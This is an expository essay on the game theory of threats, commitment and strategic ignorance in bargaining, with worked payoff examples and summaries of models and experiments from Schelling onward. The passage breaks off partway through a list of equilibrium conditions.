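# Commitment and resistance to threats in bargaining when agents do not know each other's policies

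## How a threat works, and why a flexible target is exposed

In bargaining, two parties would both gain from some agreement, but each wants a different one. A buyer and a seller, for example, may both prefer a sale to no sale and still disagree about the price. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), argued that a bargainer can often gain power over an opponent by giving up some of its own freedom of choice. An opponent that keeps its options open and always picks the best one available may then find that its best option is to give in.

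Theorists disagree about how a flexible target should protect itself. It might commit first, avoid learning of the threat, follow a policy of ignoring the threat, or refuse some of the time. It might also make its own commitments depend on the other side's, or limit the damage a carried-out threat would do. Much of the disagreement is about what happens when neither side knows how the other will respond.

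### The threat game

A threat is a pledge to harm a target unless it concedes, where carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off than if it had never made the threat. If the speaker would want to inflict the harm anyway, the announcement is only a warning.

Schelling drew much the same line. Someone who says he will fight if attacked is usually describing his own incentives, whereas a driver who threatens to ram any car that does not give way does not want to do it, even after a car refuses. The line is harder to draw than these examples suggest. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, for example, treats extortion and haggling over the gains from a trade as having the same payoff structure.

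Suppose an extortionist tells the owner of a warehouse to pay or lose the building. Burning it would bring the extortionist no money and some risk of arrest. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are these:

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat; the target concedes | 4 | -6 |
| Threat; the target refuses and the threatener carries it out | -2 | -10 |

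*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture first given in 1959, uses a game of this kind, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes.

An agent's best reply is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the agent believes the others do. An agent's policy is a full rule for what it does after each thing it might observe. Game theorists usually call this a "strategy", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as a program giving the player's action at every point where she might have to choose. "Pay if threatened" and "refuse if threatened" are both policies, and an owner has one or the other even if nobody ever threatens her.

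The first case is an extortionist who has made no binding commitments. We can work out what happens by backward induction, reasoning from the last move to the first.

1. The last move comes after a refusal. The extortionist can burn the warehouse and get -2, or walk away. Suppose that walking away puts both sides back at 0. He walks away.
2. The owner, one move earlier, foresees this. Paying gives her -6 and refusing gives her 0, so she refuses.
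3. The extortionist, at the start, foresees both steps and sees that the threat will gain him nothing.

His threat is not credible because the owner knows he would not want to carry it out. Ellsberg thought most threats are inherently implausible in this way, because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off. He listed four ways for a threatener to overcome this: binding himself irrevocably, staking something he would lose by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming or being irrational.

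The first two of these are commitments. A commitment is a step that removes or penalises some of an agent's later options, so that it will act as announced even when it would otherwise prefer not to. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" proves little, because at $19,000 he would still come out $1,000 ahead. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, the forfeit would exceed his gain from the house, so he would rather walk away. If the seller sees the bet and cannot get it cancelled, the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

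The extortionist can do something similar. Say he pays an accomplice in advance to burn the warehouse unless the money arrives by Friday, and then makes himself unable to call the accomplice off. Step 1 no longer applies, because the extortionist no longer has a last move. If the owner clearly understands the arrangement, she pays, because a payoff of -6 is better than -10. The extortionist foresees this and makes the threat, because a payoff of 4 is better than 0.

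The commitment has to be conditional. An accomplice with orders to burn the warehouse whatever happens would give the owner no reason to pay. Schelling made this point with a small two-player game in which a player gains nothing by fixing a single action in advance. To deter the other player, he must commit himself to a policy of taking one action if the other player gives way and another if they do not.

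The owner knows the payoffs, reasons correctly, and takes the better of her two options, but she still ends up at -6. She would have ended up at 0 if the extortionist had known that she would never give in. An extortionist who is sure of refusal compares -2 with 0 and leaves the warehouse alone.

Setting the policies against each other shows where the trouble lies. Each cell gives the threatener's payoff first.

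| | Target's policy: concede if threatened | Target's policy: refuse if threatened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Binding threat | 4, -6 | -2, -10 |

Two cells are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In one, the threatener makes a binding threat and the target concedes. In the other, the threatener makes no threat, and the target would have refused one. The target loses nothing by this policy of refusal because it never has to carry it out.

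Backward induction rules out the second equilibrium. If a binding threat arrived, refusing would leave the target 4 worse off than conceding, so a target that makes best replies would not refuse, and a threatener who knows this is not deterred. The target's refusal has the same defect as the unbound extortionist's threat, because neither agent would want to carry out what it has announced. The threatener has removed the defect from his threat by committing himself, but the target's refusal still has it. Most of the proposed protections are attempts to fix the defect on the target's side, or arguments that it was never a defect.

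Schelling advised a prospective target to show its obstinacy before the threatener commits to the threat, because showing it afterwards does no good. He added that sincere obstinacy may work better than pretended obstinacy because it is more convincing, but that if the threatener is not convinced and commits anyway, both sides lose.

"Before" in this advice refers more to what each side knows than to when it decides. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. Even if one firm fixes its plan months earlier, the two are in effect moving at the same time if neither knows the other's plan when it decides. Similarly, an owner who decided years ago never to pay extortionists, but told nobody, has done nothing to deter them.

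### The break-even refusal rate

A target need not be certain to refuse in order to deter. Let *q* be the probability that the threatener assigns to refusal. A binding threat then gives him 4 with probability 1 − *q* and -2 with probability *q*, so his expected payoff is

4(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 4 − 6*q*.

Making no threat gives him 0. The two are equal when *q* = 4/6, or 2/3. If he thinks refusal more likely than that, the threat loses him money on average and he does better to stay at home. In general, if *g* is what the threatener gains from a concession and *c* is what carrying out the threat costs him, the break-even refusal rate is

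*g* / (*g* + *c*), which here is 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3.

The target's losses do not appear in this formula because the refusal rate at which threatening stops being worthwhile depends only on the threatener's stakes. Doubling the damage from the fire would put more pressure on the owner to pay, but it would not change that rate. If the concession were worth 40 to the threatener and the cost of carrying out the threat stayed at 2, the target would have to refuse more than 95% of the time (40/42). As *c* shrinks towards zero, the required rate approaches 1, so threats that cost little to carry out are the hardest to deter by refusing.

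Refusing too rarely is worse for the target than never refusing. Facing a binding threat, a target that refuses with probability *q* can expect -6(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or -6 − 4*q*. At *q* = 1/2, the threatener still expects to gain 1, so it still threatens, and the target expects -8 instead of the -6 it would get by always conceding. Refusing helps the target only when the threatener puts *q* above two-thirds and stops threatening. Because the threatener acts on its own estimate of *q*, a target that always refuses gets no protection if the threatener believes it refuses half the time.

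### Chicken

In the threat game only one side can threaten. Many bargaining situations are more symmetrical, and the usual model for them is Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each player either yields or is aggressive:

| | Other player yields | Other player is aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yield | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |
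| Be aggressive | 6, 2 | -10, -10 |

A player does best by being aggressive if the other yields (getting 6 rather than 4) and by yielding if the other is aggressive (2 rather than -10). The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which neither player randomises, each favouring a different player. Because the payoffs are symmetric, they don't determine which of the two will occur.

Theorists have used Chicken to model conflicts much larger than a road race. For example, *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis as a version of Chicken that unfolds over time. One participant in an online discussion, *the game theory of blackmail*, argued that any trade also has a component of Chicken, because each side can threaten to call off the deal unless it gets better terms.

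The first player to visibly commit to aggression wins, because the other must then choose between payoffs of 2 and -10. The aggressor doesn't need a conditional policy here and can simply fix their own action and let the other side find out. Schelling described the same logic for a bargain in which any deal beats no deal. Whoever commits first gets their preferred terms, but if both commit by mistake, they lock themselves into a stalemate.

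This makes self-protection more awkward in Chicken than in the threat game. In the threat game, an owner can commit to refusing extortion without taking anything from anyone. But when a Chicken player commits to aggression to avoid being exploited, they exploit the other player, who has the same reason to commit first.

When neither player can see what the other has done, each must estimate the probability *p* that the other is aggressive. Aggression gives 6 − 16*p* on average, and yielding gives 4 − 2*p*. A player therefore does better to be aggressive if their estimate of *p* is below 1/7, or about 14%, and to yield if it is above.

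### Three kinds of ignorance

So far one side has mostly known what it was facing. Real bargainers often do not, and they can be ignorant of quite different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) separates uncertainty about the structure of a game, about the moves that players have already made, and about what the other players will do. (It also lists uncertainty about what the others are thinking, which matters here mainly because it feeds into guesses about what they will do.)

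The warehouse owner may not know whether arson would lower the extortionist's payoff by 2 or whether the extortionist would enjoy it. If the extortionist would enjoy it, he doesn't need an accomplice to make his threat credible.

**Ignorance of actions already taken.** The owner may know the payoffs exactly but not know whether the extortionist has already hired the accomplice. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, where a commitment binds its author as soon as it is signed but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. Either of them may therefore sign a commitment without knowing that the other has already signed one.

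The extortionist may know the owner's payoffs and that she has done nothing so far, but still not know her policy, including whether she would pay.

The last of these causes the most trouble and is easy to assume away. According to the encyclopedia, work on games with unknown payoffs has by convention assumed that every player chooses optimally given its information and is uncertain only about payoffs. A player who learned the others' payoffs would then know which choices they could rationally make. The mathematics does not require these assumptions, according to the same entry.

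A player's policy can stay hidden even when all the payoffs are known, for at least three reasons. The simplest is that payoffs often don't determine what a rational player will do. In Chicken, both players can know every payoff, yet yielding and aggression are still best replies to different guesses about the opponent. Chicken has more than one equilibrium, as do most games in which the players' interests are not strictly opposed.

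Another reason is that a policy covers situations that may never arise. Two owners whom nobody has ever threatened have identical records, even if one would pay at once and the other would let the building burn. Only a threat would reveal the difference, and the threatener wants to know it before he makes one.

The remaining reason is that agents can differ in how they choose. Some settle on a plan at the start and carry it out without reconsidering, while others decide afresh at each step. For an agent that remembers its own past moves, a theorem by the mathematician Harold Kuhn shows that the two methods lead to the same choices. But the theorem assumes that everyone else's behaviour is fixed, and in the threat game, whether the threatener makes a threat depends on which kind of target he thinks he has. An owner who planned to refuse gets 0 if the threatener believes it, whereas an owner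 who decides afresh gets -6 if the threatener can predict the owner's choice. Both owners have the same payoffs in the table, so he cannot tell from the table which kind he is dealing with.

If each side knew the other's policy in the threat game, nobody would burn anything. The extortionist would leave the refuser alone and collect from the conceder. The worst outcome for both, (-2, -10), requires a misjudgement. An extortionist who thinks the owner has a one-half chance of refusing expects to gain 1, so he hires his accomplice. If the owner turns out to be a refuser, they end up with that worst outcome. In Chicken, both players can misjudge each other. If each thinks the other has a 10% chance of being aggressive, each expects 4.4 from committing to aggression and 3.8 from yielding, so both commit and get -10.

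## The case for binding oneself first

A target can protect itself by making a binding commitment before the threatener does. The warehouse owner, for instance, could make herself unable to pay and let the extortionist know before he hires his accomplice. As in Chicken, committing first also works as an attack.

Schelling treated the two uses as a single subject. In a later memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled getting the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* instead of the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice, before writing the 1956 essay. The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Schelling (1980) reissued with a new preface.

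### Weakness as strength

Schelling thought that ordinary strengths can be handicaps in bargaining. A man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A government that cannot collect its own taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse to a more capable one.

Schelling traced this to the structure of bargaining over a fixed gain. Each side would take less rather than lose the deal, and each knows that the other would too. So at any division they consider, at least one side would accept less, and the other knows it. A commitment ends this regress because one side can no longer retreat. He compared commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that the two parties to an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. A driver who visibly speeds up until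 he cannot stop leaves the other driver with the last chance to avoid a collision.

Delegation is one way of giving up that chance. A buyer can send an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and will not meet again for months, or hand the matter to someone with different incentives. For example, an insurance company's threat to sue after a car accident carries more weight than a motorist's, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. Similarly, union officials can persuade their members that management can afford a $2 wage and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. The officials then cannot accept $1.60 without risking their own jobs. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reviews some experimental support for delegation. In a study by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), either side benefited from sending a delegate whose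 incentives the other side could see.

Other devices prevent retreat or penalize it. Schelling's examples include a token force of troops stationed where it could not escape. Slantchev (2005), in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, lists burning bridges and delegating alongside "audience costs", the penalties leaders face at home if they back down from a public position.

Several of Schelling's devices are purely defensive. A police officer who writes a car's licence number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver leaves the driver nothing to gain from a threat. The time lock on a bank vault works similarly. Negotiators who have authority to discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars give the other side no chance to make a threat about a third tariff. All of these devices remove the target's ability to concede, so it no longer matters whether conceding would be its best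 reply.

### What a commitment needs

A commitment fails if the committed party can undo it, if the other side cannot see it, or if the other side has already made one of its own.

The house buyer's $5,000 bet is weaker than it looks, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it and threaten otherwise to sell the house for $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. The bet then only moves the negotiation to the seller and the third party. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would be impractical. He also imagined firms that would hold such contracts and whose business would depend on never renegotiating them.

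Announcing a commitment is not enough to make it visible. Schelling found it hard to imagine a firm commitment to a wage of about $2.07, because nothing about that number explains why a negotiator would stop there and not at $2.02. A commitment to a principle that happens to produce the number, such as profit-sharing, is easier to believe, since giving way would discredit the principle. Vague terms also make a threat less credible. Once a threat has failed, both sides would rather it not be carried out, so a target that sees a loophole in advance will expect the threatener to use it. A target may doubt even a clear commitment. Slantchev's example is NATO's doctrine of massive retaliation, the threat of nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union if it invaded Western Europe. The French doubted that the United States would risk nuclear war for Paris, and eventually built their own weapons.

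The penalty for backing down also has to be large enough to prevent bluffing. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) compares such penalties, called audience costs, with "burning money", which means spending resources up front to show resolve. Large audience costs work better, even when a state can commit in advance to how its spending will depend on its private information. But if a state cannot create audience costs large enough to prevent bluffing, burning money works better.

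To isolate the importance of timing, Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer there wins by saying "$16,000, cross my heart", unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". Schelling thought it remarkable that real people and nations have no such simple, universal way to commit themselves. Who can commit, and how convincingly, therefore depends mostly on institutions.

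A visible first commitment may not deter the other side from committing too. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which only some responders learned of the proposer's commitment before choosing their own. The information made no difference to how the responders committed.

### When both sides try

The main objection to binding oneself first is that the other side can do it too. Schelling recognized this and expected the fear of both sides committing to discourage some attempts. Whether it discourages enough of them depends on how reliable commitments are.

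Suppose two parties are splitting 10. If exactly one of them succeeds in committing, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If neither succeeds, they get 5 each, and if both do, they get nothing. Each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the other, and each party decides whether to try before learning what the other has done.

A party that abstains while its rival attempts gets 2 with probability *s* and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 − 3*s*. If it attempts as well, there are four cases:

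- Both attempts stick, with probability *s*², and it gets 0.
- Only its own sticks, with probability *s*(1 − *s*), and it gets 8.
- Only the rival's sticks, with probability *s*(1 − *s*), and it gets 2.
- Neither sticks, with probability (1 − *s*)², and it gets 5.

These average 5(1 − *s*²). Attempting therefore beats abstaining by

5(1 − *s*²) − (5 − 3*s*) = *s*(3 − 5*s*),

which is positive whenever *s* is below 0.6. Against a rival that abstains, attempting is better by 3*s*, whatever *s* is. So below 0.6 each party does better to attempt no matter what the other does. At *s* = 0.5, one party's expected payoffs are:

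| | Rival abstains | Rival attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstain | 5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt | 6.5 | 3.75 |

Both parties try to commit, so they clash a quarter of the time, and each expects 3.75 instead of the 5 it would get if both abstained. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise. Neither party has made a mistake, and knowing the other's choice in advance would not have helped.

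Above 0.6 the game becomes a version of Chicken, because the best reply to a rival that attempts to commit is to abstain. Reliable commitments, unlike unreliable ones, therefore deter rival attempts, provided each party knows which of them will attempt to commit.

Vincent Crawford (1982) gave the first formal model in which both sides try to commit themselves. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta 2012) describes it as a two-stage game. Both players first announce demands at the same time, and if the demands fit within the total, the game ends in agreement. If not, each player decides, again at the same time, whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other has offered. A player that accepts incurs a revoking cost, and if both stick there is no deal. Each player learns its own revoking cost, but not the other's, after announcing its demand and before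 deciding whether to stick.

Dutta gives a political example of this uncertainty. The Indian campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible public demands over an anti-corruption bill, and neither could be sure which way opinion would swing. Hazare attracted enormous support, which he would have lost by retreating. The government had less to lose and eventually backed down.

Crawford showed that rational players in this position can end up with no deal. The more surprising half of the result, as stated in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), is that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when high revoking costs are unlikely. In a simple case, the revoking cost is either zero or more than the whole sum, with probability *q* of the high cost. If two demands are compatible and one player asks for slightly more, that player gains if it turns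 out to be bound and its rival does not, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). It loses everything if both turn out to be bound, which has probability *q*². When *q* is below one-half, the gain is more likely than the loss, so some player always wants to raise its demand.

High values of *q* don't guarantee agreement either. Dutta finds an equilibrium for every *q* in which each player demands a share of (1 + *q*)/2 and they lose the whole sum with probability *q*². If *q* is 0.9 and the sum is 10, each demands 9.5 and expects to get only 0.95, but a player that gave in at the start would get even less, the 0.5 left by its rival's demand. Even if both players see both revoking costs before deciding whether to stick, Dutta finds an equilibrium in which each demands everything and they fail to agree with probability *q*².

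### Making attempts costly

An obvious reply is to charge a fee for attempting to bind oneself. In the example at *s* = 0.5, a fee above 1.5 would stop both parties from trying. A fee between 0.25 and 1.5 would stop a party only if it expected its rival to try. A smaller fee would change neither party's behaviour and would add to the loss.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) built a model in which attempts to commit are costly, and reached a more pessimistic result than Crawford did. As Dutta describes their model, each player has a commitment device that works with a fixed probability known to both players. If the players' demands are incompatible, each device either holds its player to the demand or forces the player to back down. When success is uncertain, both players demand the entire surplus, and they lose it whenever both devices work.

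The worked example helps to explain why. The threshold of 0.6 exists only because a lone winner leaves the other party 2. If the winner took all 10, abstaining against a rival that attempts would yield 5(1 − *s*), and attempting would yield 5*s*(1 − *s*) more. That advantage is positive for every *s* between 0 and 1, so both players would attempt, each hoping that the other's device will fail, and they would clash if both devices worked. A small fee would make abstaining the best reply only when *s* is very close to 0 or 1. At *s* = 1 the advantage is zero, so any fee would make abstaining better.

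How long a commitment lasts also matters. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's follow-up model, *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments wear off at random and players can then make new ones. The result is a war of attrition, so the loss from the clash comes through delay. The number of parties matters too. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists if a deal needs everyone's consent, whereas under any majority rule every equilibrium is efficient. Presumably this is because a majority can leave out an obstinate member, which a party to a two-sided bargain cannot do.

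### Commitments that can be revoked

The outlook improves if bargainers know what backing down would cost and if larger retreats cost more. In Muthoo's (1996) *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, both players simultaneously commit to a share, and each can later accept less at a cost that both know in advance. If their demands conflict, the outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, net of revoking costs, over the disagreement point (the payoffs each side receives if no bargain is struck). Under certain assumptions about those costs, the game has a single equilibrium, which is efficient. A player's share rises with its own marginal cost of revoking, consistent with Schelling's idea that weakness can be a strength in bargaining.

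Dutta reaches a similar result in a game where players with conflicting demands choose whether to stick to their own demand or accept the other's, and his version shows why demanding too much can backfire. Suppose the total is 10 and each side loses 1 for every unit by which it falls short of its demand. One side demands 8, leaving 2. The other can respond by demanding 4.5, which makes the two demands exceed the total by 2.5. If the second side gave in, it would get only the 2 that the first side left it and lose 2.5, so it would rather have no deal. If the first side gives in, it gets 5.5 and loses 2.5. The net 3 is better than nothing, so the first side gives in.

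Both sides make their demands at the same time, but a player that expected its rival to ask for 8 could plan this reply, so 8 cannot be an equilibrium demand. In this example, every equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomising) is an agreement that gives each side between 3.33 and 6.67. If the first side's cost of revoking rises to 3 per unit, its share lies between 6 and 8. If both sides' costs are equal and grow without limit, the possible agreements narrow to an even split. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, has since built a fuller model on the same idea. In that model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, though there are also equilibria with delay.

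Muthoo is optimistic and Ellingsen and Miettinen are pessimistic largely because they differ on one assumption. A player whose chance of being held to its demand is fixed loses nothing by demanding everything, but the player does lose something if a greedy demand makes the rival harder to move. Which assumption fits better depends on the commitment device. A politician who retreats slightly from a public demand probably suffers less than one who surrenders, whereas the extortionist's accomplice has only two options, to burn the warehouse or leave it alone.

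Being able to undo a clash after it happens, by contrast, can make things worse. Schelling noted that once two commitments have collided, both sides want to undo them but disagree about how. Suppose that in the earlier example *s* is 0.8, and that the parties manage to undo half of their clashes and split the 10 evenly. If its rival attempts commitment, a party gets 3.4 on average by attempting too and 2.6 by abstaining. If clashes could not be undone, attempting would yield only 1.8, so the party would abstain. The chance of undoing a clash therefore leads both parties to attempt commitment, and they lose everything 32% of the time.

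### Conventions about who goes first

Where *s* is above 0.6, the parties could avoid clashes if they agreed on who may commit. If custom gives that right to the seller, a buyer who expects the seller to try to commit does best to abstain, so the custom is self-enforcing. Without such a custom, the only equilibrium that treats the parties alike has each trying to commit with probability 3/(5*s*). They then clash 36% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 3.2, however reliable their commitments are.

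When *s* is below 0.6, the buyer gains by breaking a custom, so the custom needs an added deterrent. At *s* = 0.5 the buyer gains 0.25, so a fee of 0.3 per attempt would be enough to deter it. The seller would then expect 6.2 after paying the fee, and the buyer 3.5. The custom prevents the clash by letting the seller exploit the buyer, which is what a target binds itself to avoid.

Conventions about how much to demand are fairer. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who divide a new surplus in each period. Conflicting commitments destroy that period's surplus, and if both players stay flexible, they split it as they did in the last period without a conflict. If there is only one period, no player in equilibrium commits to less than the whole surplus. With repeated periods, conceding also gives a player a worse default split in the next period,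 which is a reason to resist greedy demands. As players become very patient and the payoff they lose by committing becomes very small, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half almost all of the time.

People seem to behave this way even without decades of precedent. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide 12 euros, with a proposer making an offer and a responder setting a minimum. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only responders could commit beforehand, most committed to about half, although a purely selfish responder should have committed to 10 euros. When both could commit at the same time, both clustered around half, even though proposers had nothing to gain by committing. In the later rounds, pairs in both versions wasted almost no money, while pairs without commitments still lost money to rejected offers.

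Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern. But the pairs they studied had an obvious fair split to aim for. If two parties disagree about what counts as half, each could commit in good faith to what it sees as a fair share, and both could still end up with nothing.

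## The case for staying uninformed

An owner who cannot be reached is hard to extort. Suppose the warehouse owner opens no post and takes no calls, and the extortionist knows it. She must then decide whether to send him money without knowing whether he has threatened her. If she sends nothing, he gets -2 with a binding threat and 0 without one. If she sends money, he collects 4 whether or not he has threatened her, so he does better to save the cost of hiring the accomplice. Since he gains nothing by threatening her in either case, she keeps her money and ends up with 0, even though she would have paid if she had heard a threat.

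This is strategic ignorance, which means visibly choosing not to receive information because others would exploit one's response to it. The owner can still pay, which she couldn't do if she had bound herself, but she has made sure that nobody can give her a reason to.

### Why information can hurt

Someone deciding alone usually has no reason to avoid free information. For example, suppose a trader can take a safe deal worth 5 or a venture that pays 12 or nothing with equal probability. Without further information, she picks the venture and expects 6. With a free and accurate report on the venture, she can take it when it will pay and take the safe deal when it won't, which raises her expected payoff to 8.5. A lone decision-maker who learns something can always follow the plan she would have followed without it, so learning cannot lower her expected payoff.

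The statistician I. J. Good published an argument of this kind in 1967. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that it tacitly assumes the decision-maker is certain she will update her beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Without that certainty, she can have good reason to refuse free and relevant information. For example, an owner who expects to panic on reading a threat might prefer not to read it, even if her ignorance had no effect on the extortionist.

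In games, the argument also fails because it holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. Rivals who know that a player is informed may act differently, and her freedom to ignore the information doesn't help if they expect her to use it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of games with a first-mover advantage, where seeing the first player's move hurts the second player.

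Information doesn't always hurt in games. In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997) construct games in which information benefits everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. They exempt only zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and only if the players share the same beliefs. Bargaining under threat is not zero-sum, because a fire or a failed deal can leave both sides worse off.

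### Dividing 10 without looking

Suppose A and B are dividing 10, and each demands a whole number. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. A chooses first.

If A knows that B will see its demand, A can ask for 9. B's best reply is to ask for the remaining 1, since asking for more would leave it with nothing. A could also ask for 10. B would then get nothing whatever it did, so it may as well ask for 0. If demands can be made in smaller units, the share A has to leave B to make this its best reply shrinks towards zero.

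If A knows that B will not see its demand, the two are in effect choosing simultaneously. An even split is now an equilibrium, because if each expects the other to ask for 5, neither can gain by asking for anything else. Every other pair of demands that adds up to 10 is also an equilibrium, including 9 for A and 1 for B. So is the pair in which both ask for 10 and get nothing.

Staying uninformed therefore gives B a chance of a better deal but doesn't guarantee one. If B asks for half (5) without looking, it gets 5 if A has asked for 5 or less, and nothing otherwise. If B looks, it gets 1 at most. Not looking is better whenever B thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that A will ask for 5 or less.

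This argument depends on A knowing whether B will look. If A can't tell, B should look, because it can then claim whatever A has left. A can work this out, so it will ask for 9. If B refuses to look but A doesn't know that, B gains nothing by refusing and may lose the deal.

### An experiment on refusing to look

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested these predictions at the University of Copenhagen with 100 points instead of 10. Players kept the role of A or B for 15 periods and met a randomly drawn partner in each. B first chose, irrevocably, whether to see A's demand. A learned of this choice before making a demand in one treatment (72 participants) but not in another (44 participants). After each period, both players learned the two demands, their own earnings and whether B had looked.

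Poulsen and Roos predicted that B would refuse to look when A could observe the refusal, and would look when A could not. For the first prediction, they had to assume that the two would split evenly if B hadn't looked, because the theory also allows many other divisions.

When A could observe the choice, the share of B players who refused to look rose from under 40% at the start to over 85% towards the end, and averaged 70.7% over all periods. When A could not observe it, the share averaged 18.2% and settled at around 10%. So most players saw at once that they should take useful information, but many needed practice to learn to avoid harmful information.

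Players became more likely to refuse if refusing had paid well for them before. Poulsen and Roos think that players also came to understand the game better, because refusals rose over time even after allowing for some measures of past earnings. The evidence for this is weaker, because the time trend was no longer statistically significant when they allowed separately for a player's past earnings from looking and from not looking.

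The even split was a good assumption. When A saw that B had refused to look, A asked for exactly 50 in about 90% of cases, and B asked for exactly 50 in 88%. When A saw that B would look, A asked for 63.3 on average.

The table below gives average earnings in points. The bottom row comes from a control treatment in which B could not avoid seeing A's demand.

| Treatment and B's choice | A earned | B earned | Total |
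| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice observed; B did not look | 46.1 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| Choice observed; B looked | 45.9 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| Choice unobserved; B did not look | 23.8 | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| Choice unobserved; B looked | 46.6 | 33.7 | 80.3 |
| B always saw A's demand | 48.9 | 34.6 | 83.5 |

B earned about 15 points more when visibly uninformed, while A earned almost exactly the same either way. B gained by avoiding failed deals. Some of the gap could reflect differences between the players who chose to look and those who didn't, but B also earned only 34.6 points in the control treatment, where players couldn't choose whether to look.

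Looking at A's demand hurt B much less than the theory predicts. An informed B should have received at most 1 point but got more than 30. One reason is that informed players often gave up points to punish greedy demands. In the control treatment, for example, 70% of B players who saw a demand for 80 asked for more than the remaining 20, which left both players with nothing. So A players moderated their demands partly because B might refuse.

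When B secretly refused to look, A still asked for about 60, B asked for 49 on average, and the deal usually failed. B earned about 12 points less than it did by looking.

Results from other experiments are mixed on whether people recognise that information can harm them. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025), pairs of participants played one of two games, and each participant chose whether to learn, for free, which one it was. Their partner was told of the choice before play began. Participants recognised that forgoing the information could lead their partner to cooperate more. In *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, bidders in an auction earned more when they didn't know each other's valuations, but half of them preferred to know when given the choice. Poulsen and Roos also mention a study of competing firms in which many players waited to see their rival's output, although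 producing early was better whatever the rival did. They suggest that the value of commitment is easier to grasp in a simple division of money than in a market.

### Refusing to learn facts

In the demand game, B avoids learning what its rival has done. A player can also gain by not learning facts about the world, such as what a customer needs. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) studies this in a setting where an outside designer decides what private message each player will get about some unknown fact. Earlier theory mostly assumed that players would read their messages, but in this model each player first chooses, publicly and irrevocably, whether to read the message or ignore it.

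Their example is a government agency buying internet service. The agency needs one of two technical solutions, E or F, with equal probability, but lacks the expertise to know which. It can publish a report on its operations that would let bidders work it out. A small company can invest in E, invest in F, or not invest, while a large company bids high or low. If the agency needs E, the payoffs are these, with the small company's first:

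| | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small company invests in E | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Small company does not invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Small company invests in F | 0, 0 | -2, 1 |

If the agency needs F, the rows for E and F swap places.

When both companies read the report, the small company does best to invest in the right solution, whatever the large company bids. The large company expects this and bids low, so each gets 1. Suppose instead that the large company can see that the small company hasn't read the report. If the small company invests blindly, it will be right half the time, which gives it 1.5 on average against a high bid and -0.5 against a low one. Not investing gives it 2 against a high bid and 0 against a low one, so it doesn't invest. The large company can then safely bid high, and each company gets 2. The agency gets neither the low bids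 nor the right solution it wanted.

The small company would have liked to promise not to invest, but it would have broken that promise if it had read the report. Staying uninformed makes the promise believable. One way for the company to prove that it hasn't read the report is to submit its bid before the report comes out.

To find which outcomes a designer can still bring about, Taneva and Wiseman modify a standard concept called Bayes correlated equilibrium. In that concept, the designer knows the facts and privately recommends an action to each player, and each player does best to follow the recommendation given what it reveals. Their version, "ignorance-permissive Bayes correlated equilibrium", adds three conditions:

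- Each player must also want to follow the designer's recommendation about whether to look.
- A player who ignores its message cannot match its action to the unknown fact or to the other players' messages.
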